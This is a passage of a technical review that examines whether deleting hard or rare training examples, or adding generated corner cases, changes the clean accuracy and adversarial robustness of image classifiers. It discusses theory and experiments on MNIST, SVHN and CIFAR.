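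Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to ordinary datasets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that accurate models must memorise single examples, but finds it unclear whether this applies to more typical data. It also notes that memorisation may make a model worse when many labels are wrong. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) cites further work against overgeneralising the need for memorisation. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can help a model combine rare features. If so, a rare example could be more useful than the frequency of its type suggests.

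### Why an attack makes hard examples harder

Feldman's theory does not include an attacker, whereas Lee and colleagues start from an attack on a linear classifier, σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function that turns a score into a probability. They call an example hard if it lies close to the decision boundary. For a correctly classified example at distance d from the boundary, the gradient's size is proportional to 1 − σ(d), assuming all inputs have about the same length. An attack of size ε reduces the distance to d − ε.

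Their Theorem 2 states that the attack widens the gap between the gradients of a hard example at distance d₁ and an easy one at distance d₂, as long as ε is smaller than (d₁ + d₂)/2. For example, if the distances are 1 and 4, the values of 1 − σ(d) are 0.27 and 0.02 without an attack. An attack of size 1 raises them to 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. This happens because the logistic curve is steepest at the boundary, and the attack moves the hard example onto the steep part while the easy one stays on the flat part.

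Hard examples therefore have more influence on the parameters in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The theorem does not show that this influence is harmful, and Paul and colleagues used nearly the same quantity to find examples worth keeping.

### Lee and colleagues' model of hard examples

To show that removal can hurt, Lee and colleagues add a second model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and three kinds of feature. In the table, N(a, 1) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance 1, and β is a constant between 0 and 1.

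| Feature | Normal examples | Hard examples in training | Hard examples in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (x₀) | N(ηy, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (x₁ to x_d) | N(βηy, 1) | N(βηy, 1) | N(βηy, 1) |
| Memorisation (x_d+1) | 0 | N(ηy, 1) | N(βηy, 1) |

The attacker can shift a feature by ε, where βη < ε < η. This shift weakens a feature with mean ηy but leaves it pointing to the right class on average, while it makes a feature with mean βηy point to the wrong class. The memorisation feature represents whatever lets a network recognise a particular training image. It is strong and robust during training, but weak on new images.

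Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the non-robust features no weight, because an attack turns them against the model. It divides the weight between the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio m to n. Two theorems follow:

- On normal test inputs, both clean and robust accuracy fall as n grows (Theorem 6).
- On hard test inputs, clean accuracy rises as n grows, but robust accuracy falls (Theorem 7).

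Theorem 7's split between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack arises because the model relies more on the memorisation feature as n grows. On a new hard input, this feature points weakly to the right class, so relying on it more raises clean accuracy. An attack reverses the feature's direction, so relying on it more causes more errors.

An invented example shows the sizes involved. It has 40,000 normal training examples, with η = 2, β = 0.25 and ε = 1. The model adds a constant b = 0.5 to every score, except in the last row, where b is zero.

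| Hard training examples | Normal inputs, clean accuracy | Normal inputs, robust accuracy | Hard inputs, clean accuracy | Hard inputs, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 96.3% | 81.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 96.3% | 81.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| 20,000 | 96.0% | 80.5% | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| Any number, with b = 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 30.9% |

Almost all of the change is on hard inputs, where robust accuracy rises only because the model nearly ignores the input. With only 5,000 hard examples, the memorisation feature has so little weight that the constant b determines the prediction for nearly every hard input. The model therefore puts nearly all of them in the same class and is right half the time, and perturbing them does not change its prediction. With ten classes instead of two, a model that ignored its input would be right about a tenth of the time.

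### Weak points in the model

As the last row of the table shows, none of the four accuracies depends on the number of hard examples when b is zero. On a normal input, adding hard examples shrinks the score without changing its sign, so it affects accuracy only if there is a constant that can outweigh the smaller score. Lee and colleagues assume in their proofs that b is not zero, but the loss from which they derive the weights does not include b. The two classes are also equally common and mirror each other, so nothing in the set-up explains why training would produce a nonzero b.

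The derivation also assumes that the attacker cannot shift a feature that is absent from an example, so the memorisation feature of a normal example stays at zero under attack. If the attacker could shift it by ε like any other feature, giving it weight would make normal examples easier to attack. Adversarial training would then use the memorisation feature only if n(η − ε) > mε. This condition fails in every row of the invented example, so the model would never learn the feature and the effect in Theorem 7 would disappear.

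The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that hard examples contain no robust feature. Under this assumption, a hard test input has no feature that the model can still use after an attack, and training on more hard examples could not help. The theorem's conclusion about hard inputs is therefore close to its premise.

Lee and colleagues defend the assumption with an experiment on the 5,000 hardest images. Networks trained on these images withstood attacks on them, while networks trained without them withstood attacks on almost none. They reason that if these images had robust features, the network would have learned those features from the other 45,000. Feldman's theory suggests another explanation, that a rare form may have a robust feature no other form shares. How Lee and colleagues selected the images also contributes to the result, since they chose the ones that networks most often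 got wrong during training.

A better test is whether memorising rare training images helps with new images of the same kind. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar test. As adversarially trained networks memorised atypical training images, their clean accuracy on atypical test images rose to about 40%, but their robustness on those images hardly improved.

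This fits Lee and colleagues' description of a feature that helps on clean inputs and fails under attack, but it does not prove that the robust feature is missing. The same paper cites earlier theory that robust accuracy requires far more training examples than clean accuracy does. A rare form might have a robust feature that a network cannot learn from one or two examples. If so, collecting more examples of the form would make more sense than deleting the few that exist.

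### Label errors as openings for an attack

The theoretical case for removing examples is stronger when they are mislabelled. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* how a network can fit wrong labels, do well on clean test inputs and still be easy to attack.

Suppose that most inputs fall into small balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs of only one class. If a ball contains a mislabelled training example and the model fits it, an attacker can make the model misclassify any other input in the ball by moving it onto that example, a distance of at most 2ρ. This works even if the model is right everywhere else in the ball.

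Their Theorem 1 gives the number of training examples at which this is likely to happen in every ball. Let the balls together hold at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and let each hold at least c₂/k. Errors flip each label independently with probability q. For any model that fits all n training examples, at least a share c₁ of inputs is open to an attack of size 2ρ, with probability at least 1 − p, once

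n ≥ (k / (q c₂)) × ln(k / p)

With 100 balls that hold 90% of inputs in equal shares, 1% of labels wrong and p = 5%, this comes to about 84,500 examples. Each ball then contains between seven and eight mislabelled examples on average. So an attacker can fool the model on 90% of inputs even though 99% of the labels are right.

Feldman's theory gives no reason to keep these errors, because each has many correctly labelled neighbours. Deleting or correcting them should improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. But the result covers attacks of size 2ρ, which may be larger than those that matter in practice, and it assumes that errors fall at random. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) improves on the theorem and reports experiments in which natural label errors harmed robustness less than uniformly random ones. This may be because people tend to mislabel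 ambiguous images, which would leave many of the balls without an error.

Removing label errors is also not enough to make a model robust. Sanyal and colleagues construct data with no label errors on which a straight decision boundary can fit every training example and approach zero clean error, but always remains vulnerable to attack on some inputs. A more complicated boundary avoids this weakness. In another construction, which does contain label errors, a model using one representation of the inputs cannot fit the wrong labels and makes no errors on clean or attacked inputs. With a different representation, the model can fit all the wrong labels and still have zero clean error, but its error under attack is at least 10%. A better representation can therefore prevent a model from fitting wrong labels without removing any data.

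Adversarial training may act as a partial filter. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the label errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks also failed to fit some correct but atypical examples, which is the same mistake that filters make. The effect depends on the setup, since the networks in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* fitted nearly all the atypical training images.

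### When cleaning pays

Theorists have also studied when cleaning data makes a model more accurate, leaving attackers aside. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) studied examples that several people had labelled. In their analysis, cleaning means replacing each example's labels with the majority vote, so every example stays in the training set.

They fitted a linear classifier to the data and asked how quickly its decision boundary approaches the true one as the number of labellers, m, increases. If the model correctly describes how labellers make mistakes, the variance of the estimate falls as 1/m when every label is used, but only as 1/√m when majority votes are used. With 16 labellers, ignoring constants, using every label cuts the variance to a sixteenth, and majority voting cuts it to a quarter. If the model describes the mistakes wrongly, extra labels stop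 helping the method that uses them all, while majority voting still improves at its slower rate.

Cleaning therefore protects against a wrong model of the errors, but it hurts when the model is right. Majority votes also make the classifier overconfident, because they hide disagreement. If six people call a picture a boot and four call it a sneaker, the vote records only "boot". Deleting the picture would lose even more information. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) adds evidence that cleaning makes learning more robust when the error model is wrong, but many of its results assume that the number of labels per example grows without limit. Which problems need cleaning remains an open question.

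Model size matters too. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, analyse a simple linear network that has to learn several unrelated tasks, some of which may be junk. Its rank r limits how many independent patterns it can represent. Each pattern has a strength σⱼ, numbered from strongest to weakest, and the lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise

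A network of rank r learns the r strongest patterns and loses the rest. If a junk task has strength 3 and a useful task has strength 1, a network of rank 1 learns the junk task and fails at the useful one. A network of rank 2 learns both, so deleting the junk task would not improve it.

This result assumes that the inputs of different tasks do not overlap, so a network can tell them apart. It does not cover the case Sanyal and colleagues describe, in which nearly identical inputs have contradictory labels and a network becomes vulnerable because it can fit every example. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect incorrectly labelled data to harm even large models.

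The amount of data also affects which examples are worth keeping. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that the best rule is a slight modification of keeping the hard examples when data are plentiful relative to the input dimension, and keeping the easy ones when data are scarce. A filter that deletes hard examples would then be most useful to developers with little data, who are also the most likely to have only one example of a rare form. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) also derives conditions under which discarding data improves accuracy, but notes that its theory still has to be extended to models closer to practical deep networks.

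### How both accounts can be true

Feldman's theory predicts that removing rare examples lowers clean accuracy on rare inputs. Lee and colleagues' Theorem 7 implies the same for hard inputs. Only Lee and colleagues make a prediction about robust accuracy, which they expect to rise.

Both effects can occur in the same data. In the earlier example with one common form and 100 rare ones, suppose the common form belongs to class A and all the rare forms to class B. Suppose also that each rare form the network learns brings the decision boundary within an attacker's reach of another 0.2% of all inputs, all of them from the common form. Finally, suppose the network fails on every rare input under attack, as in Lee and colleagues' account.

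When trained on all the data, the network learns roughly 63 rare forms and has a clean accuracy of 96.3%. Under attack, it fails on all the rare inputs, which are 10% of the total, and on common-form inputs that make up about another 12.6% of the total, so its robust accuracy is about 77.4%.

If a filter deletes all the rare examples, only class A remains in the training set, and the network predicts A for every input. No attack can change that prediction, so robust accuracy rises to 90%. Clean accuracy falls to 90% because the network misclassifies every rare input.

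## Experiments with ordinary training: removing corner cases and adding them

Early experiments on real images found the same loss of clean accuracy and gain in resistance to attack. Liu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Less is More*, deleted the training images that a network was least sure of, retrained in the ordinary way and attacked the result. Other teams also looked for inputs that a network handles badly, but added them to the training set. Both approaches seemed to make networks more robust.

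### Culling digits by confidence

Liu and colleagues tried two filters. The font filter rests on the assumption that a handwritten digit is easy to read if it looks like a printed one. They rendered the digits of 340 Windows fonts in three sizes and at seven angles, and trained a network on most of the resulting 71,400 images. Although its training data contained no handwriting, the network classified 88% of the MNIST training images correctly. They then deleted every MNIST image for which the network gave the recorded label a probability below a chosen cut-off.

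The self-filter uses a network trained on the dataset itself and deletes the images that this network classifies with low confidence. Networks nearly always assign high confidence to images they have trained on, so the cut-offs had to be extremely high. Even a cut-off of 0.999 removed only 3,565 of the 60,000 MNIST images. The self-filter may also miss label errors that the network has memorised, because it measures confidence after training.

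At the strictest cut-offs, the font filter left 30,618 MNIST images and the self-filter left 24,678. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% throughout, compared with 99.3% for the network trained on all the images.

The digits in SVHN vary too much in colour, angle and lighting for fonts to serve as a standard, so Liu and colleagues used only the self-filter. The table lists their cut-offs and the resulting clean accuracy.

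| Confidence cut-off | Training images left | Share removed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,556 | 0% | 94.26% |
| 0.7 | 39,330 | 3.0% | 93.68% |
| 0.9 | 38,153 | 5.9% | 92.74% |
| 0.99 | 34,408 | 15.2% | 91.30% |
| 0.999 | 28,420 | 29.9% | 89.41% |
| 0.9999 | 21,378 | 47.3% | 85.82% |
| 0.99999 | 14,000 | 65.5% | 85.29% |
| 0.999999 | 8,043 | 80.2% | 79.56% |
| 0.9999999 | 4,081 | 89.9% | 58.14% |

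One version of the paper stops at 89.41%, and the last four rows come from a fuller version. The text of both versions also gives 98.62% as the accuracy of the unculled SVHN network, without explaining why this differs from 94.26%.

By the 0.999 cut-off, the error rate had nearly doubled, from 5.74% to 10.59%. The hardest images seem to have contributed the most to accuracy per image. Deleting the first 2,403 added about 149 errors on the 9,790 test images, or roughly six per 100 images deleted. Deleting the next 9,733 added about 326, or roughly three per 100. If only the number of images mattered, the first deletions should have added the fewest errors per image, because the network still had almost all its data. The pattern fits Feldman's theory that rare examples contribute disproportionately to clean accuracy, although Liu and colleagues trained only one network per cut-off, so some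 of the differences may be noise.

Removing corner cases may do more harm than this experiment measured, because many of the inputs most likely to be affected were probably no longer in the test set. Before the experiment began, Liu and colleagues discarded every digit less than ten pixels wide or tall from both the training and test sets, on the grounds that even people struggle to read them. This shrank the test set from about 26,000 digits to 9,790.

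### A large gain under one attack and a modest one under another

Liu and colleagues attacked the culled networks themselves, with full access to their parameters. One attack was the iterative gradient sign method, which works much like PGD. With five steps on MNIST, it reduced the unculled network's accuracy to 53.3%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 82.8% with the strictest font filter and 92.6% with the strictest self-filter.

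The Carlini–Wagner attack instead searches for the shortest perturbation that produces a particular wrong answer. It fooled every network, whether or not corner cases had been removed from the training data. Removing them only meant that the attack needed larger perturbations. On MNIST, the average perturbation length rose from 2.1 to 2.55 with the font filter (21%) and to 2.63 with the self-filter (25%).

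These results can both be right. Five gradient steps move an image only a limited distance. If most images lie just within that distance of the boundary, moving the boundary a quarter farther away stops the attack from reaching it, and accuracy rises sharply. Accuracy did fall when the attack took 10 or 15 steps, although the culled networks kept an advantage. The 25% increase is therefore probably a better measure of the effect than the jump from 53.3% to 92.6%.

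Part of the jump could also come from the attack failing, which the experiments do not rule out. A network trained only on very easy images may give its answer a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

The Carlini–Wagner attack had to reach a chosen wrong class, and another wrong class may be closer, so its figures are not robustness radii either.

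### Using the culled network as an alarm

Liu and colleagues also used removal to detect attacks. They ran each input through both the culled and the unculled network and measured how far the two sets of probabilities differed. They treated a large difference as a sign of an attack.

On MNIST, the alarm was set to let 98% of ordinary images pass. With the font filter, it caught between 95.56% and 100% of the Carlini–Wagner images, depending on the attack's settings, but only 33.80% of the images from the five-step gradient attack. The culled network correctly classified nearly all the images the alarm missed. The drawback was lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, where the combined system was right 94.8% of the time.

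On SVHN, a mild filter worked best. With a cut-off of 0.9, the alarm caught 94.67% of the images made with the basic setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack and let through 94% of ordinary images. With a stricter cut-off of 0.999, it caught only 83.22% of the attack images. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on a training set that had become too small. They left for future work the question of whether an attacker who knows about the alarm could evade it.

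### Why outliers might weaken a network

Liu and colleagues suggest that outliers stretch the decision boundary. Suppose the training set contains a 4 with a nearly closed top. To fit it, the network must extend the region for "4" towards the 9s. This helps the network classify similar 4s later, but the training set contains too few of them to determine exactly where the extension should end. The extension may include some points that belong to the 9s, and an attacker can push an ordinary 9 onto one of those points. Liu and colleagues call this "negative generalization".

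Sanyal and colleagues' theory describes almost the same geometry for examples with wrong labels. Here the label is right, so deleting the example removes useful information. Liu and colleagues accept this and conclude that outliers improve generalisation but weaken robustness. They offer the stretched boundary only as speculation, and did not test whether successful attacks end up near the deleted images.

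In their view, adding adversarial examples to the training data might work because it fills in the thinly covered regions, so the network can learn a more complicated boundary in the right place. Removing corner cases instead gives up those regions and keeps the boundary simple.

### No comparison with random removal

Liu and colleagues trained 12 networks for MNIST and 10 for SVHN, all listed in the fuller version of the paper, but none on a random subset of the data. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing outliers specifically rather than from training on less data. The strictest self-filter removed 59% of MNIST, and a network trained on so much less data could differ in many ways, including how far its decision boundary lies from typical images.

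The filters also changed the mix of classes. As the cut-offs rose, 0s and 6s made up more of the training set, and 1s and 9s made up less. The share of 8s fell under the font filter but grew under the self-filter, presumably because handwritten 8s differ more from printed ones than other digits do. A good control would therefore remove as many images from each class as the filter did, but choose them at random. If a model trained on the remaining images gained nearly as much distance under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the removal of outliers would explain little of the filter's effect.

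MNIST and SVHN are also easy tests, because removing half of either dataset can still leave enough examples of every common shape. Removing half of CIFAR-100 would leave only 250 images per class.

### Removing surprising examples

Surprise adequacy offers another way to choose which training examples to remove. *AI robustness analysis with consideration of corner cases* (2021), by the team that had adapted the score to corner cases, compares a network's robustness radii before and after removing likely corner cases from the training data and retraining. The experiments used MNIST and industrial inspection images. The abstract reports that removal improved robustness "to some extent" but gives no figures.

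The abstract describes a comparison between the original network and the retrained one, but does not mention random removal. Filtering could also cause problems in industrial inspection, where the system has to find defects. A rare kind of defect is likely to look surprising, so a filter could remove the few examples of it, and the average radius over all test images would barely change.

The radius itself is difficult to measure. The abstract mentions only "a practical robustness analysis method", but researchers often estimate radii with an attack such as DeepFool, which Ouyang and colleagues cite as a tool for testing robustness. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the current input. For two classes, let f(x) be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The shortest step to the boundary of the linear approximation is

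δ = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. If the score is 3 and the gradient has length 2, the step has length 1.5. The attack takes this step, computes a new approximation and repeats until the network's answer changes.

Like other attacks, DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the radius, because the real boundary is curved and the attack may miss the nearest point on it.

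DeepFool gives an upper bound on the radius, and this bound can rise while the true radius falls. Suppose the original network has a true radius of 1.4 on some image and DeepFool finds 1.5. After removal the true radius is 1.3, but the boundary has become more curved and DeepFool finds 1.8. The measured radius has risen by 20% even though the true radius has fallen. Removal changes the shape of the boundary, so DeepFool's error may differ before and after.

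Running several different attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each image reduces the problem. Formal verification can prove that no perturbation below a certain size succeeds, which gives a lower bound. But Wang, Chen and colleagues point out in *RobOT* that it takes a lot of computation and works only for limited kinds of network.

### Adding surprising examples instead

Before turning to removal, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers need to take detected corner cases into account when they retrain a network. That could include deleting them, but most researchers in software testing have done the opposite. They see a corner case as the equivalent of a bug and fix it by training on it.

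In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) used the surprise score they had invented to choose adversarial images for further training. They attacked a network, sorted the adversarial images by surprise and drew 100 at random from a chosen range of scores. The narrowest range covered the lowest quarter of the surprise scale, and the widest covered all of it. They trained the network on these images for five more epochs, then tested it on all the adversarial images from the same attack. They repeated each run 20 times.

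The table gives average accuracy on the adversarial images when they selected by distance-based surprise.

| Dataset and attack | Before retraining | 100 images from the lowest quarter | 100 images from the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 11.65% | 15.60% | 27.69% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 8.92% | 12.80% | 13.61% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 6.13% | 14.86% | 13.12% |
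| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.31% | 44.21% | 46.21% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 77.5%, comes from the top row. It is the relative gain from 15.60% to 27.69% between two ways of choosing the 100 images. Retraining as a whole raised accuracy in that case by 16 percentage points.

The widest range gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups. This supports choosing varied examples, but it does not show that the most surprising ones are the most useful, because every range included the least surprising images. Kim and colleagues also did not include a comparison that ignored surprise. The way they measured surprise sometimes mattered far more than the range. Accuracy on the MNIST Carlini–Wagner images reached 92.56% when they scored surprise by how improbable an image's activations are, against 13.61% when they used the distance-based score.

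Kim and colleagues raised accuracy against one repeated gradient attack on MNIST from 9.38% to about 95% by retraining with 100 added images. Gains like this probably overstate the improvement in robustness, because the test images came from attacks on the original network. A network can learn to recognise one set of perturbations and still misclassify new ones, so a fair test would attack it again after retraining, as Liu and colleagues attacked their culled networks. Kim and colleagues also do not report accuracy on clean images after retraining, so it is unknown whether the network became worse on ordinary inputs.

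### Adding generated test cases

Other tools generate corner cases automatically. DeepXplore alters an image until several separately trained networks disagree about it, while also trying to activate units that earlier tests left inactive. DeepTest alters driving scenes, for example by blurring them, rotating them or changing their brightness.

Kim and colleagues retrained Dave-2, a network that predicts the steering angle from a camera image, with added images from DeepXplore. They measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual angles. On scenes with a black rectangle covering part of the view, adding 100 images cut this error from 0.42 to between 0.054 and 0.059, depending on the range of surprise. They also generated DeepTest images for another steering network but could not resume its training, so they have no retraining result for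 those images.

Activating more units is a doubtful goal if the purpose is robustness. Wang and colleagues instead chose cases by how the loss behaves around them. For a generated case x, they computed

FOL(x) = ε ‖∇f(x)‖₂

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss and ε is the size limit. A value near zero means that the loss has almost stopped rising, so the case is about as damaging as any other near it. Their preferred rule keeps equal numbers of cases with very low and very high values, so that the network trains on both strong and weak attacks.

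Wang and colleagues added up to 10% of the generated cases to the training sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and retrained networks that had previously had only ordinary training. Cases from DeepXplore improved robustness by 48.36% on average. Cases from DLFuzz and ADAPT, two other tools that aim to activate more units, improved it by 31.18% and 53.39%. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues ran their own generator and ADAPT for 20 minutes each. Their generator produced fewer cases, about 13,700 against 17,900, but those cases improved robustness by 51.1% on average, against 34.17% for ADAPT's.

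The gains did not carry over well to other kinds of test. Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks that had been retrained on images from gradient attacks. Average accuracy was only 19.44% on cases from DeepXplore, 17.64% on those from ADAPT and 13.93% on those from DLFuzz. Their main robustness test also used a fixed set of 20,000 adversarial images for each dataset, so it may overstate the gains in the same way as Kim and colleagues' test.

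### When added cases do harm

In *TWINFUZZ*, a 2026 conference paper, Dai, Mo and colleagues first trained each network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, so it already had some resistance to attacks when they fine-tuned it on generated cases equal in number to 10% of the training set. The table shows average robust accuracy over 11 combinations of network and dataset. BIM is the same kind of repeated gradient attack that Liu and colleagues used, and MIM adds momentum, which keeps successive steps pointing in a similar direction.

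| Source of the added cases | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting networks) | 28.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepXplore | 24.5% | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| DLFuzz | 25.8% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| ADAPT | 34.8% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| RobOT | 46.9% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| TwinFuzz | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |

Training on DeepXplore's cases halved robust accuracy under BIM, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helped. Differences in the networks' earlier training may explain this. A network with ordinary training has little resistance to lose, so almost any perturbed images can help. A network that already resists gradient attacks can lose some of that resistance by training on cases designed for another purpose.

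TwinFuzz adds corner cases to the training data, but it benefits from removing badly distorted ones. It keeps a generated image only if a robust network and a weaker one give the same answer for it. Adversarial images usually fool the weaker network, so agreement suggests that the image has fooled the robust one too. TwinFuzz also discards images that look too different from the originals. Without this second filter, robust accuracy fell by 19.2 percentage points under DeepFool, 10.9 under BIM and 14.6 under MIM.

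Dai and colleagues also generated cases from one attack and tested with another. When RobOT started from DeepFool images, robust accuracy under BIM was 47.7%, slightly below the 48.1% of the starting networks. TwinFuzz reached 60.7%. Much of RobOT's gain in the table therefore depends on testing with the same attack that its cases came from.

Even well-designed methods for choosing cases can do worse than random selection. This happened in a study by Hu and colleagues, cited by Dai and colleagues, in which 70% of the candidate data came from outside the original distribution. Studies that add cases therefore need a random control as much as studies that remove them do.

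### Using weak examples to decide what to add

*A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* (Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues, 2025) uses corner cases to find out which kinds of perturbation a network handles worst, which requires neither removing them nor adding more like them.

They make 50 copies of each training image with small random changes and run them through the network. A copy scores zero if the network classifies it correctly, and otherwise scores the probability the network gives to its wrong answer. The image's score is the average over its copies. If the network misclassifies 30 of the 50 copies with an average probability of 0.8, the score is 30 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.48. Images with high scores, which they call weak robust samples, are corner cases in the formal sense.

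For CIFAR-10, they took the 10,000 training images with the highest scores, in equal numbers from each class, and applied six attacks and 15 natural corruptions, such as frost, blur and noise, to them. These images were harder to classify than the usual test images under every corruption except brightness. With frost, one network had an error rate of about 45% on the weak training images and under 30% on the test images.

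Nuhu and colleagues then picked the most damaging corruption from each of four groups and retrained the network on altered copies of the whole training set, along with the originals. The loss they minimise is

L(p_orig, y) + β · JS(p_orig, p_corrupt) + α · L(p_adv, y)

where p_orig, p_corrupt and p_adv are the network's probabilities for the original image, a corrupted copy and an attacked copy. The JS term grows when the network gives different answers for the original and the corrupted copy. The constants α and β set how much each part counts.

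The table shows results for three of their networks. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Clean error, before → after | Average error under attack, before → after | Average error under corruption, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.10% → 6.31% | 53.07% → 12.15% | 31.65% → 10.89% |
| AllConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.10% → 25.02% | 66.80% → 29.18% | 56.69% → 34.83% |
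| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 18.54% → 18.64% | 93.37% → 36.10% | 56.96% → 39.38% |

Most of this improvement probably comes from adding altered copies, rather than from using weak examples to choose them. Nuhu and colleagues also trained a version with attacked copies and a standard set of corruptions instead of the chosen ones. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the average error under attack was 56.02% with ordinary training, 17.88% with the standard corruptions and 10.56% with the chosen ones. Choosing the corruptions thus accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 45-point reduction.

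The figures for adversarial attacks may understate how vulnerable the networks are. An AllConvNet trained with AugMix, a method that uses corrupted images but no adversarial ones, had an error of only 18.41% under PGD on CIFAR-10. Such a network should do much worse against a strong PGD attack aimed at it, so the attacks were probably weak or aimed at a different network. The results for natural corruption don't have this problem, because fog and noise don't depend on the network's parameters.

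### Adding and removing concern different examples

Liu and colleagues removed mostly natural oddities, such as digits in unusual handwriting, while the other teams added artificially altered copies of existing images. An altered copy of an ordinary 7 keeps the label "7", so it gives the network a reliable label close to the decision boundary. Deleting an oddly written 7 may remove the only labeled example of its kind. A developer could remove oddities and add altered copies, or could delete label errors and add altered copies of everything else.

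None of these teams collected more natural examples of a rare kind, such as more digits in the same odd handwriting. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, collecting them might be the best remedy, because they would show the network where the stretched part of the boundary should end.

Adding examples can also lower clean accuracy. *DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which raising the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network to 45% lowered its clean accuracy by up to 15%. It also notes that many methods for repairing networks avoid such losses only by using small perturbations. This may partly explain why the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 90.39% to 90.13%. Wang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a third of the limit that Nuhu and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues address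 the loss by keeping the original parts of the network, adding replacements for some of them and using a switch to choose between them for each input.

On SVHN, clean accuracy fell by 1.71 percentage points when Wang and colleagues added generated cases, and by 1.52 points when Liu and colleagues deleted the hardest 5.9% of images. The two teams used different networks, attacks and versions of the dataset, so these similar losses in accuracy may have come with very different gains in robustness.

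## Experiments with adversarial training: removing hard examples

Hard images have more influence in adversarial training than in ordinary training, so deleting them should help more. Experiments on small photographs mostly support this, but the gains are modest, and they shrink when the developer also stops training at the right moment.

### Deleting the hardest images

Lee and colleagues scored each CIFAR-10 training image by how often a network misclassified it during training, then deleted the images with the highest scores. Their network was a WideResNet-28-10, a fairly large image classifier. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit usually written as 8/255. The robust accuracies below come from adaptive auto attack, which is stronger than PGD and adjusts its starting points as it runs.

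| Training images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 5,000 hardest | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |

Deleting 5,000 images raised robust accuracy by about as much as it lowered clean accuracy. Deleting another 5,000 raised robust accuracy by 0.80 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.74 points. Beyond 10,000 deletions, robust accuracy also began to decline.

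The gain also depends on the strength of the attack. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested at an attack limit of 4/255, deleting the hardest 5,000 images raised robust accuracy from 71.96% to 72.64%. At 2/255, deleting them lowered it from 83.04% to 82.70%. This fits their theorem that attacks increase the influence of hard examples on training, since a weak attack increases it only a little.

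### The effect of the class mix

Some of the ten classes contain more of the hardest images than others. Lee and colleagues count birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs as the hard classes. Their network, trained on all the images, withstood attack on 35.98% of test images from these classes and 67.62% from the other five.

They therefore tried deleting the hardest 10% of each class instead of the hardest 10% overall. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trains the network on clean images and adds a penalty for differences between its predictions on the clean and attacked versions. Without removal, robust accuracy was 54.08%. Deleting the hardest images overall raised it by between 0.17 and 0.56 points, depending on which of four difficulty scores they used. Deleting equal numbers from each class changed it by between −0.11 and +0.14 points.

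Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing the classes makes the filter less effective, because the filter then keeps harmful images in the hard classes and deletes harmless ones in the easy classes. A less favourable explanation is that a network trained on fewer cats predicts "cat" less often, which could help it withstand attacks on images of other animals while it does worse on cats. Robust accuracy for each class after removal would help to distinguish between these explanations, but Lee and colleagues report it only for a method that deletes nothing.

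### Images that a network can only memorise

Lee and colleagues' networks withstood nearly all attacks on the 5,000 hardest images when those images were in the training data, and about 0% when they were not. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still withstood many of the attacks on them.

In another test, they trained networks on only 10,000 images. Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 gave a clean accuracy of 77.60%, nearly as high as the 78.46% from the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training at 8/255, the easiest images gave a clean accuracy of 61.63% and a robust accuracy of 39.56%, while the hardest gave 19.92% and 8.68%. That robust accuracy of 8.68% is below the 10% expected from random guessing.

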